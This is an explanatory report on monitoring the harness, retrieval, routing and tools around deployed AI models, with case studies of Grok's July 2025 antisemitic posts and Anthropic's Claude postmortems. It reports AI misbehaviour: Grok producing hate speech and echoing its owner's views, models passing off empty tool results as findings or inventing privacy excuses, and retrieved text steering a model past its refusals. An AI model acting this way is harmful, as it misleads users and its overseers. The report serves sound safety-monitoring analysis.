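# Monitoring the tools, retrieval and routing around deployed AI models for effects on safety

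## What counts as an auxiliary component, and how it can affect safety

A deployed AI assistant consists of a language model and the software around it, which decides what text the model receives, which version of which model receives it, and what happens to the output. A few of these surrounding programs are safety-classified components, which are formally designated as performing a safety function and held to stricter requirements for that function. One example is a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon. An auxiliary component is any part outside the model that has no such designation, such as a tool the model can call, a pipeline that fetches documents for it, or a router that chooses which model answers. Engineers usually manage these parts for speed, cost and answer quality. Whether to also monitor them for their effect on safety is a newer question.

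The same model behaves differently depending on its harness, the software that assembles its input, keeps its history and runs its tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects measurements of this effect. On a benchmark of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not equalise computing effort. The paper also cites an OpenAI evaluation in which the measured tendency of the company's models to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and instructions, compared with the research set-up. That figure is preliminary and self-reported, and it does not show which part of the set-up made the difference, but it suggests that safety does not depend on the model alone.

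### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer asks a pharmacy chain's AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for her back pain. Her prescription record lists warfarin, a blood thinner, and taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A good answer warns her, and giving that warning is a safety-relevant function, meaning one whose loss or weakening can lead to harm.

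The harness first combines her question with the chain's standing instructions and the earlier messages. Long conversations do not fit into the model's input, so the harness shortens them. A degraded harness may cut the message in which she mentioned a stomach ulcer and still send a well-formed input.

The router then selects the model or server that handles the request. Often, it sends easy questions to a small, cheaper model and hard ones to a larger model. Usually, a fallback model or procedure takes over when the first choice is blocked or unavailable. A degraded router may misclassify a medical question as easy or pick a server with outdated settings, and the customer still gets a fluent answer in either case. The boundary between router and harness is partly a matter of convention. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts routing rules as part of the harness, and *What makes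 a harness a harness* (2026) includes the retry logic that switches models. It helps to keep the two apart because sending a correct input to the wrong model is a routing failure, which differs from a harness failure that gives the right model the wrong input.

Retrieval finds documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers, a technique engineers often call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the usual design, a program converts each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The customer's question is converted the same way, and the index returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some documents are always closest, so a broken index still returns something. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company where a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new conversion model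 while questions still went through the old one. Average similarity between questions and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The index still returned its usual number of documents, and the model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

The model, the only step here that is not auxiliary, reads all this material and has faults of its own. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) separates errors that arise inside a model despite a correct prompt, such as hallucination, from input errors and operational errors, although all three look the same to the customer.

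Before answering, the model may make a tool call, a structured request to other software that returns text or data. Here it asks the pharmacy's database for her current prescriptions. A degraded database can reply with a success code and an empty list, which is also what the model would see if the customer took no medicines. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, fed such empty or malformed results to four older models, two from OpenAI's GPT-4o family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. In 56.6% of 396 valid runs, the model presented the broken result as a real finding. The test was small, and current models may do better, but a better model does not remove the ambiguity in the data.

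Finally, the harness passes the model's text through formatting and length limits, and perhaps a safety filter. A formatter that cuts long answers can remove a warning in the last sentence. If engineers keep a trace, the linked record of every step taken to answer one request, they can later find which step removed the warning.

### Function, degradation and failure

To tell whether any of these parts has got worse, one needs to know its function, meaning what it is there to do, in terms that can be checked. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference work for engineers of reliable systems by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines failure by the function itself. A service can therefore meet its written specification and still fail, if the specification is faulty. Suppose the pharmacy's specification requires the index to return ten documents within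 200 milliseconds. An index with mismatched conversion models would meet that requirement every day. A better statement of the function is that a question about two medicines brings back the leaflet on their interaction, if one exists. Engineers can check this with probes, which are test requests with known correct outcomes sent through the live system. They can also set a performance criterion, a limit fixed in advance that requires action when crossed, such as fewer than 98 correct leaflets in 100 probes.

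Degradation means that a component still runs but does its job worse. For example, an index might return leaflets that are six months old. A functional failure means that the component no longer does what its function requires, whether or not it reports an error. Degradation can therefore become functional failure without any event that signals the change. An outright failure, such as a crash, is easier to handle because it usually produces an error message.

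Paul and Nandy's figures give some idea of how much easier crashes are to detect than silent failures. They analysed 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. On average, engineers detected crashes in 12 minutes and silent failures in 4.2 days, and 51% of the incidents involved silent degradation. These figures need some caution because the company incidents come from a small number of organisations and nobody outside has checked the collection. One incident is also hard to believe as described, since it depends on a threshold changing from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic stores as the same number. The selection also lowers the average detection time for silent failures, because it included only incidents with a documented root cause, which silent faults that nobody noticed don't have. Still, the gap is wide enough that crashes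 probably are detected faster.

Monitoring of auxiliary components deals mainly with degradation and outright failure. Defending against deliberate attack requires access controls and adversarial testing as well as measurements of function. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malicious faults from others by the objective behind them, but the system's records may not show that objective. For example, a document that someone has poisoned and one that a program has misread can contain the same false dose. An attacker can also study the probes and make sure they keep passing, which doesn't happen when an index simply goes out of date. Earlier checks can be exploited too. Gertler and colleagues describe tools that change after vetting but are still trusted because of it.

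### Built to protect, or harmful when it fails

Engineers in older fields judge whether a part matters for safety either by its purpose, meaning whether it was built to protect people, or by its consequences, meaning whether its failure could cause harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, uses purpose. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the standard's definition of a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state". Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses consequences in its entry for *item important to safety* (2014). The entry covers any item whose malfunction or failure could expose a nuclear site's staff or the public to radiation, whatever the item is for.

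The two tests give different results for the pharmacy's retrieval index. The chain built the index so that the assistant could answer questions about its shops and products, and it holds opening hours and return policies as well as the medicine leaflets. It is a convenience by purpose, but it matters a great deal by consequence because the bleeding warning depends on a leaflet that the index has to return. The opposite can also happen. If the chain kept a second index just for safety notices that were all in the main index too, the second index would be safety equipment by purpose, but losing it would change nothing as long as the main index worked.

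Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem. The 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines the two tests, counting an item as important to safety if it belongs to a safety group "and/or" if its failure could lead to radiation exposure. The glossary reserves the narrower term "safety system" for systems provided to shut the reactor down safely, remove leftover heat from the core or limit the consequences of accidents. It gives the reactor coolant system as an example of something important to safety that is not a safety system. Coolant carries heat out of the core every day so that the plant can make electricity, and losing it can be disastrous. The pharmacy's index is also important to safety without being a safety system, though the stakes are far smaller.

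Even nuclear engineers use the terms "safety related" and "important to safety" inconsistently when they classify equipment (Baroni et al., 2022). An AI company that borrows these terms should say which test it is applying. The EU AI Act and the US rule on nuclear maintenance also depend on this choice.

### Three routes from a fault to harm

Applying the consequence test requires showing how a fault in an auxiliary component could reach the customer, since otherwise every part would be suspect. There are three main routes.

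An auxiliary component can make a model's answers unsafe by failing to supply information the model needs. For example, if the index stops returning the leaflet on ibuprofen and warfarin, the assistant could tell a customer on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine for a sore back. The error would come from the missing warning, even though the model is as careful as before. Missing information can also lead to a false refusal. When Singh added a line about privacy and data security to the models' instructions, answers that invented a privacy or policy reason for a failed lookup rose from 1 run in 396 to 15 in 380. One answer blamed privacy protocols for the absence of a patient's allergy history, when the tool had returned no usable data. The counts are small, but a nurse who reads such an answer will look for permission to see the data, and nobody will repair the database.

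An added input can change how the model behaves. Suppose a search tool begins to return whole forum threads instead of summaries, and an assistant that declined yesterday to suggest a dose above the label repeats one from a thread today. Retrieved text enters the same input as the operator's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. A monitor that checks only whether the needed documents arrive would miss this fault, because they all still arrive.

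The router can also send a request to a different model or safeguard. *At a busy hour, the router sends overflow traffic to an older backup model that has no dosage filter. The backup fully answers a request that the main model would refuse.* The index and the tools may work perfectly, and the main model would still pass every safety test that the chain ran before launch, but those tests do not cover requests sent to the backup.

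### Evaluating the parts together, and where that would stop

Tests of single components may not reveal a harmful answer that depends on several of them at once. Neumann and Singh argued this in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). (Jatinder Singh, the second author, is not the Singh who tested the failing tools.) They describe "flow-on effects", in which one component's output, or a filter it applies, changes what the next component works on. Current audits mostly fall into two groups. Some examine the model, or vary one component while holding the others fixed, and so miss effects that appear only in combination. Others examine the finished application from outside, which may show that something went wrong but not which component caused it. Different companies often own different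 components, so typically nobody sees the whole chain.

Neumann and Singh give the example of a mental health chatbot for employees. Someone writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the combined text a crisis, the model writes a crisis response, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. One could defend each step on its own. They want audits that trace such interactions between components, to complement tests of the model.

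The paper argues from an invented example and does not measure how often cascades happen. Paul and Nandy report that in 34% of their incidents, a fault in one component grew as it passed through others. This figure comes from the same unchecked collection as their detection times, so it is better evidence that cascades occur in practice than of how often they occur.

The opposing worry is that a duty to monitor every part would have no limit. Neumann and Singh themselves note that what counts as a component depends on the observer. An outside auditor may see a content moderation service as one part, while the people who run it see a model with filters, review queues and customisation layers. An AI agent may also choose its tools while it works, in which case nobody can list the parts in advance. The consequence test widens the duty further, because through enough intermediate steps even a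 wrong server clock could keep the customer from getting her warning. Checks also add delay. In Paul and Nandy's test system, checks on the quality of what passed between components added a median of 120 milliseconds per request, and validators of meaning added 80 to 150 milliseconds. Such delays are tolerable at two or three points but would not be at fifty, and someone would also have to respond to the alarms.

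The first part of this worry seems answerable, since every engineering analysis has to stop dividing a system somewhere. Avižienis and colleagues stop where further structure cannot be discerned or is not of interest. Gertler and colleagues warn that unlimited detail would make systems impossible to compare, so they use eight functional components of a harness, including context and memory, tool interfaces and permissions. They include a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost. But they based the list mostly on coding agents and intended it for describing systems. It shows that one can count the parts at a useful level of detail, but not which of them deserve monitoring.

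That further decision is called scoping, and neither test is enough to settle it alone. The purpose test gives a short list that omits the pharmacy's index, and the consequence test, applied loosely, excludes nothing. A workable compromise would be to start from a named safety-relevant function, such as the bleeding warning, and include any part whose faults could reach it by one of the three routes. Engineers could then drop a part if they can show freedom from interference, meaning that a fault in one part cannot spread and make another violate a safety requirement. They could drop the pharmacy's opening hours, for example, but only after the chain has moved them to a separate index whose contents never enter the model's input for a medical question.

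## Grok in July 2025: a change upstream of the model

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owns the social network X. X users can tag it in a post to get a public reply. On 8 July 2025, many of those replies were antisemitic. CBS News reported that Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and, when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, answered Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Refusing to produce such content is a safety-relevant function, and xAI traced the failure to a component outside the model.

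### From the update to the shutdown

xAI explained the incident four days later, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "an upstream code path" for the bot went live. Upstream means earlier in the processing, so this code did its work before the model received anything. The update was active for 16 hours and brought back a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that a company has retired but not deleted.

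xAI blamed three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its answer, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. But the model also receives the earlier posts in a thread, so the effect of an instruction to match their tone depends on who wrote them. Under a post about baseball it produces banter, and under a string of neo-Nazi jokes it can produce another one. xAI said that the bot had put following the thread ahead of refusing "unsavory requests".

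Users noticed the problem on Tuesday, 8 July. Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* reports that people saw Grok repeating "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. Some users told the bot that it had misidentified the person it was attacking. CBS News found that Grok's replies acknowledged the error several times and then carried on as before, sometimes in the same conversation. xAI says its own staff saw the bad replies that morning. It later thanked the users whose feedback had helped to identify them, in a passage reproduced in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025).

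xAI gives 3:13 pm Pacific time as the moment it switched the bot off, more than three hours after its staff had seen the problem. From outside, the shutdown looked gradual. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described text answers stopping first, while the bot went on producing images for a time. Users could still talk to Grok privately, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported, and the public bot came back on 12 July together with the apology.

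### A code fault and a prompt fault

xAI called the cause a code path independent of the language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called it a faulty system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the harness places before a conversation. Both descriptions can be right, because they refer to different points in the same chain. The code added old lines to the instructions, and the model then received the altered instructions. An engineer looking for where the error entered would find the code, and one reading the model's complete input would find bad text in the prompt.

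An earlier incident shows why the difference matters in practice. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 am Pacific time, somebody at xAI changed Grok's prompt without authorisation so that it would give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a user had asked about a baseball player's statistics. In February, xAI had also blamed an employee for adding an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

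After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change, according to a statement carried by IT-Online. The Decoder reported that xAI also promised stricter internal review and a 24-hour monitoring team. Publication and review protect the file that contains the prompt. According to xAI, the extra lines in July came from elsewhere in the code, so a reviewer could have checked that file on the night of 7 July and found nothing wrong.

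### What the tests missed

xAI says it tests in two stages before it releases changes to the bot. It evaluates the language model alone, then connects it to the bot's prompt and tools and tests the whole against the kinds of people who use X. This is close to the joint evaluation that Neumann and Singh ask for, and yet the update got through. Perhaps nobody ran the tests, because a change to upstream code did not look like a change to Grok. Or the tests ran but contained no sufficiently hostile threads. xAI's public explanation does not settle which.

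xAI's remedies would help in either case. The company deleted the added lines, replayed the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and introduced more checks before release and monitoring afterwards. It also said it had "refactored the entire system", meaning it had reorganised the code, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. The Decoder noted that the revised instructions told Grok to treat subjective views from X users, as well as those from the media, as biased, which at least addresses the echoing.

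Fourteen senators and two members of the House wrote to Musk on 21 July (U.S. Senate, 2025) to ask which safety tests xAI completes before an update, whether it had followed a different process in May and July, which checks it had added after May, and whether any test had shown warning signs. They asked for answers by 11 August. The questions were sensible, but the ones about July concern the improved Grok that Musk announced on 4 July, not the code change of 7 July that xAI blamed, so xAI could have answered them truthfully without mentioning that change.

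### What outsiders can verify

Screenshots preserve the posts, and journalists saw the bot stop and return, but the cause is much harder to check. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for the line about political correctness in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. This is consistent with xAI's account, since retired lines added by other code would not appear in the published file. The line could also be missing because the history is incomplete, as xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand.

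Another possible explanation is that xAI had changed the public prompt shortly before the incident, telling Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, citing a programmer at the nonprofit CivAI, dated this change to Monday 7 July, while Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, placed it over the preceding holiday weekend. Czopek connects the antisemitic posts with this public instruction, which is easy to confuse with the line xAI blamed because both mention political correctness. xAI removed the public instruction from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use, apparently in response to the incident, which suggests that someone there thought it might have contributed. The Daily Dot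 reported that users also found strange replies from as early as 5 July, though these may not have been antisemitic.

xAI's main evidence is a set of ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of the input to see which ones produce the behaviour. It published the conclusion without the outputs. Outsiders could repeat some of this work. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters sent 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, each time under a system prompt that xAI had used on a different date. One could send hostile threads in the same way, with and without the three blamed lines, and with and without the public instruction. The results would show which text is enough to produce such replies, assuming that the interface still offers the same model. They would not show which text the live bot received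 on 8 July, for which one would need xAI's logs.

The timing is weaker evidence for xAI's explanation than it looks. The 16 hours run from the update to when xAI switched the bot off, so they do not show that the replies improved once the old lines were removed. Comparing the bot before and after the shutdown does not help much either, because xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July while the public bot was down. The explanation is specific and plausible, and may well be correct, but the public has only xAI's statement as evidence that the old lines caused the replies.

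### Whether "independent of the model" settles responsibility

Even if xAI is right about the code, the model still wrote the posts. The three lines xAI blamed were instructions to write blunt, human-sounding replies that matched the thread. A model that refused hate speech reliably enough could have followed them in ordinary threads and declined in the worst ones. Musk seemed to accept this on 9 July when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In its first statement, on the evening of 8 July, xAI also mentioned updating the model where its training could be improved. Early statements are often wrong, so the later change of emphasis is not suspicious in itself, but the final account does not make the earlier diagnosis false.

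The best argument for xAI's wording is that engineers should look for what changed. If Grok behaved acceptably under its usual instructions, then the update changed its behaviour, and deleting the old lines was the quickest repair. xAI also says that no other service using its models was affected. This points to the bot's own code, but the evidence is limited because a service that does not give the model threads written by hostile strangers would probably not have exposed the same weakness.

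Before xAI published its explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that the update was an early release of Grok 4 and that a repair would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI's account contradicts her guess about the release. Her doubt about the model itself is harder to dismiss, but giving the same lines and threads to other companies' models would test it. If most of them refused, much of the fault would lie in Grok's training. A system card, the safety report that AI companies customarily publish with a model, might have included relevant refusal tests, but xAI released even Grok 4 without one, according to Nolan's (2025) *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

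So "independent of the model" describes where the change happened and leaves open how much the model contributed to the harm. xAI is still responsible, because it trained the model, wrote the code around it and ran the bot. At most, the phrase divides the blame among the company's own teams. It would matter more if one company had supplied the model and another the code around it, because each could then blame the other and be partly right.

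### The search faults of 15 July

A week after the shutdown, xAI described two more problems, this time in Grok 4, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Both came through retrieval rather than the deprecated instructions. In one case, when a user asked for Grok's surname, the model had none, so it searched the internet and drew on a viral meme about its earlier public failure, in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

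The other problem arose when users asked what Grok thought. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that since xAI had made it, it should look up what xAI or Musk had said. Outsiders had already found this behaviour. In *Grok*, a post of 11 July, Willison (2025) describes asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible trace showed that Grok searched X for Musk's posts only, and it answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The system prompt and search instructions that Grok displayed on request contained nothing about consulting Musk.

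In both cases, as far as anyone can tell, the search tool worked properly and returned pages that matched the query. Monitoring its speed or relevance would have shown no degradation. The model caused the problem by searching at all and by giving the results too much weight. These faults are milder than the antisemitic posts, though a political answer copied from the company's owner can mislead people who take it for an independent judgement.

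xAI first repaired the prompt. It told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and to avoid searching when a question concerned its identity or preferences, and it later added the words "even when asked" to the latter instruction. A developer's comment in the prompt also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. Here xAI openly treated the model as part of the problem. The evidence is better too, because users could see the searches and Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt, whereas nobody outside xAI could see the input that the bot received on 8 July.

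### Checks that could have caught the faults

A program that compares the live system prompt with the last version a reviewer approved would have caught the May change within minutes. To catch the July change, it would have had to check the complete instructions the model received after all the upstream code had run. It could then have flagged the extra sentences without anyone having to judge whether they were dangerous.

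That comparison would miss bad text that somebody had approved, so xAI also needed to test Grok's behaviour. It could have replayed a fixed set of hostile threads after every change upstream of the model, including changes that did not touch the model or the prompt file. As a last resort, counting repeated phrases in the live replies might have worked. The members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, and a limit set far below that number could have stopped the bot automatically.

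Testing before launch would probably not have revealed the surname fault in the form xAI described, because the meme dates from 8 July, the day before Grok 4 came out. Asking the live bot simple questions about itself every day, with search switched on, could have revealed the fault once the meme had spread. xAI could have looked for the borrowed opinions by scanning its traces for searches that named Musk when the user's question had not.

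## Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 postmortems: misrouted requests and lost session history

A fault that makes answers only somewhat worse, and only for some users, is harder to notice than the one behind Grok's posts in July 2025, and it can last for weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two postmortems (engineers' reports on what went wrong) about faults of this kind, one covering August and September 2025 and the other March and April 2026. Both times the faults were in the software around the model, and users noticed the decline before Anthropic's own tests detected it.

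### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). In the summer of 2025 Anthropic was preparing a one-million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4 and had configured separate servers for it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that, from 5 August, the router sent some short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic has not explained why servers set up for long inputs handled short ones badly.

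At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none gets too many. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The original fault was more than three weeks old by then. A reviewer who looked only at the load-balancing change would probably have found little to object to.

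Misrouting affected a much larger share of people than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Much of this difference is due to heavy use. At a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, with each message routed independently, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message after about 45 messages.

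The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had answered the first one. The messages were therefore not independent, which concentrated the harm on fewer people. One user could get degraded answers for a whole conversation while a colleague with the same question saw nothing wrong.

Misrouting affected few requests made through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

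Anthropic deployed corrected routing logic on 4 September. The rollout reached all of its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices from Anthropic, listed the fault as resolved in its entry for 9 September, before the rollout was complete. Most of the effect may have been gone by then, but a customer who relied on the notice had no reason to keep checking.

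Two faults in how the servers chose tokens overlapped with the misrouting. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic had exposed that bug by removing a December 2024 workaround that it thought it no longer needed.

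Anthropic disclosed one of these overlapping problems before it disclosed the misrouting. Willison quoted a notice that Claude Opus 4.1 had degraded from 25 to 28 August because of a change to the serving software, which Anthropic had since reversed. A reader could easily have assumed that this change explained all the complaints.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, came out on 23 April 2026 and concerns the harness. Claude Code works through a task in many steps, and the model writes out its reasoning as it edits files and calls tools. The harness normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can later refer to the reasons for its earlier actions.

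Keeping the history costs money, because the model needs the whole conversation again for every new message. Anthropic's servers keep a cache, a stored copy of the processing already done, and drop it after a period without use. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained in a Hacker News discussion started by mfiguiere that if a user returned to a 900,000-token session after more than an hour, the servers had to process all of it again, which used up a large part of the user's allowance. Anthropic first tried advising users to clear old sessions, then tried removing old tool results, old messages or old reasoning. Removing the reasoning worked best.

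On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug instead repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. Users saw Claude repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances faster than expected.

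A hypothetical case shows how this could matter for safety. A developer asks Claude Code to free up disk space. Claude works out that one folder holds the only backup of a customer database and leaves it alone. The developer goes to lunch, comes back and asks for more space. The history still lists the folders Claude deleted but no longer includes its reason for sparing this one, so Claude could now delete the backup. Clearing Claude's reasoning once, as Anthropic intended, could have caused the same mistake. The bug made it more likely, because even if Claude worked out the reason again, it would soon lose it.

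Some users in the Hacker News discussion also objected to the intended design. One often left sessions idle for hours or days, intending to resume them with everything intact. Another wanted the program to show the cost of resuming and let the user decide. The 10 April fix stopped the repeated deletions but did not address these objections.

### Two changes that worked as designed

Anthropic's other two changes contained no bug. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default effort, the setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most people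 left it at medium, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

Monitoring for errors would have found nothing here. A performance criterion might have helped, but only if someone had decided beforehand how much quality to give up for speed.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. They found that the length limit lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The limit could have caused only a small part of the complaints, because it was in force for four days and the complaints had begun in early March.

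It is unclear whether Anthropic removed all such instructions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who said the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after the announced removal. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", do not come from the line Anthropic had published, so they may belong to other instructions with a similar purpose.

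All three changes also reached Cowork, another Anthropic product. Cowork runs on the same harness, according to a post from the company's developer account quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*. Programmers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

### Why detection took weeks

The misrouting lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, and the repeated deletion of reasoning lasted 15 days. Both are well above the average of 4.2 days that Paul and Nandy gave for detecting silent failures, although their figure excludes repair time.

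Anthropic admitted after the 2025 faults that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed. A fault in 0.8% of traffic barely changes such a score. The evaluations also missed the degradation because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When a wrong code edit makes a test fail, for example, the model reads the error and tries again, and an evaluation that scores only the finished program records a success. This kind of recovery offers little reassurance about safety-relevant functions, because if the pharmacy assistant leaves out the bleeding warning, no test fails and the customer has no reason to ask again.

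Engineers could not simply read the bad conversations, because Anthropic restricts their access, especially to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. Loosening that restriction would do more harm than good, so checks that don't require anyone to read a conversation are preferable. To detect the misrouting, a program could have compared the length of each request with the type of server that handled it and counted the mismatches, without anyone judging the answers. To detect the deleted reasoning, a program could have checked that the number of reasoning blocks the harness sent with each request grew as the session went on.

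Anthropic's staff were also poorly placed to notice the 2026 bug because many used a build of Claude Code meant for testing new features instead of the public one. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public build. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a test had to continue for several turns after the break because the deletion on the first turn was intended. The change that introduced the bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

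In both years the faults affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not point to one cause. In August 2025 one person might see stray Thai characters, another might get poor answers for a whole conversation, and most saw no problem. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. In 2026 it began investigating in early March, when only the effort setting had changed, so it was already looking into an earlier problem when users began complaining about forgetfulness after 26 March.

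Complaints are also common when nothing has broken. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", which OpenAI denied. Some scepticism is reasonable, because investigating every such wave of complaints would waste a lot of effort, but Anthropic seems to have been sceptical for too long. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, then attributed the problems to changes it had made for users' benefit. Some customers said they felt "gaslit".

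Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and nothing in either postmortem contradicts this. However, the postmortem that repeats the denial also describes a deliberate decision to have the model reason less by default. This is consistent with the denial because the harness sets the reasoning effort and the model itself did not change, but users who get a worse answer can't see which of the two caused it.

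Stella Laurenzo measured the decline from outside Anthropic by auditing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings are consistent with both the lower effort and the deleted reasoning, but can't separate their effects. A drop in the number of files a coding assistant reads before it changes one could also serve as a simple warning sign.

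### The missing measurements of safety

Both postmortems are about quality. Anthropic lists safety evaluations among its usual checks on infrastructure changes. But neither postmortem includes a refusal rate or any other measure of safety behaviour for the periods when the faults were active, so refusals may have weakened, become more frequent or stayed the same.

The routing bug seems unlikely to have stopped Claude from refusing harmful requests altogether, because the misrouted requests still reached Sonnet 4, which presumably kept its training to refuse. But whatever made its answers worse could also have affected its judgement of borderline requests. Deleting Claude's reasoning could have done more damage in long sessions, where its caution about a file or a command may rest on something it worked out an hour earlier. These are guesses, but Anthropic could test them if it has kept the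 faulty configurations. It could run its refusal tests on short requests sent to the long-context servers, and on sessions that lose their reasoning at every turn.

The closest outside evidence concerns insecure code, which can harm people who have never used Claude. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security issues and task completion, so it does not show how much security declined, and it isn't tied to any one of the three changes. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates compare different models rather than one product before and during a fault, and they are too close together to suggest a decline.

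### The remedies, and whether Anthropic carried them out

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, continuous evaluation on its production systems, and tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy. It had already added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process.

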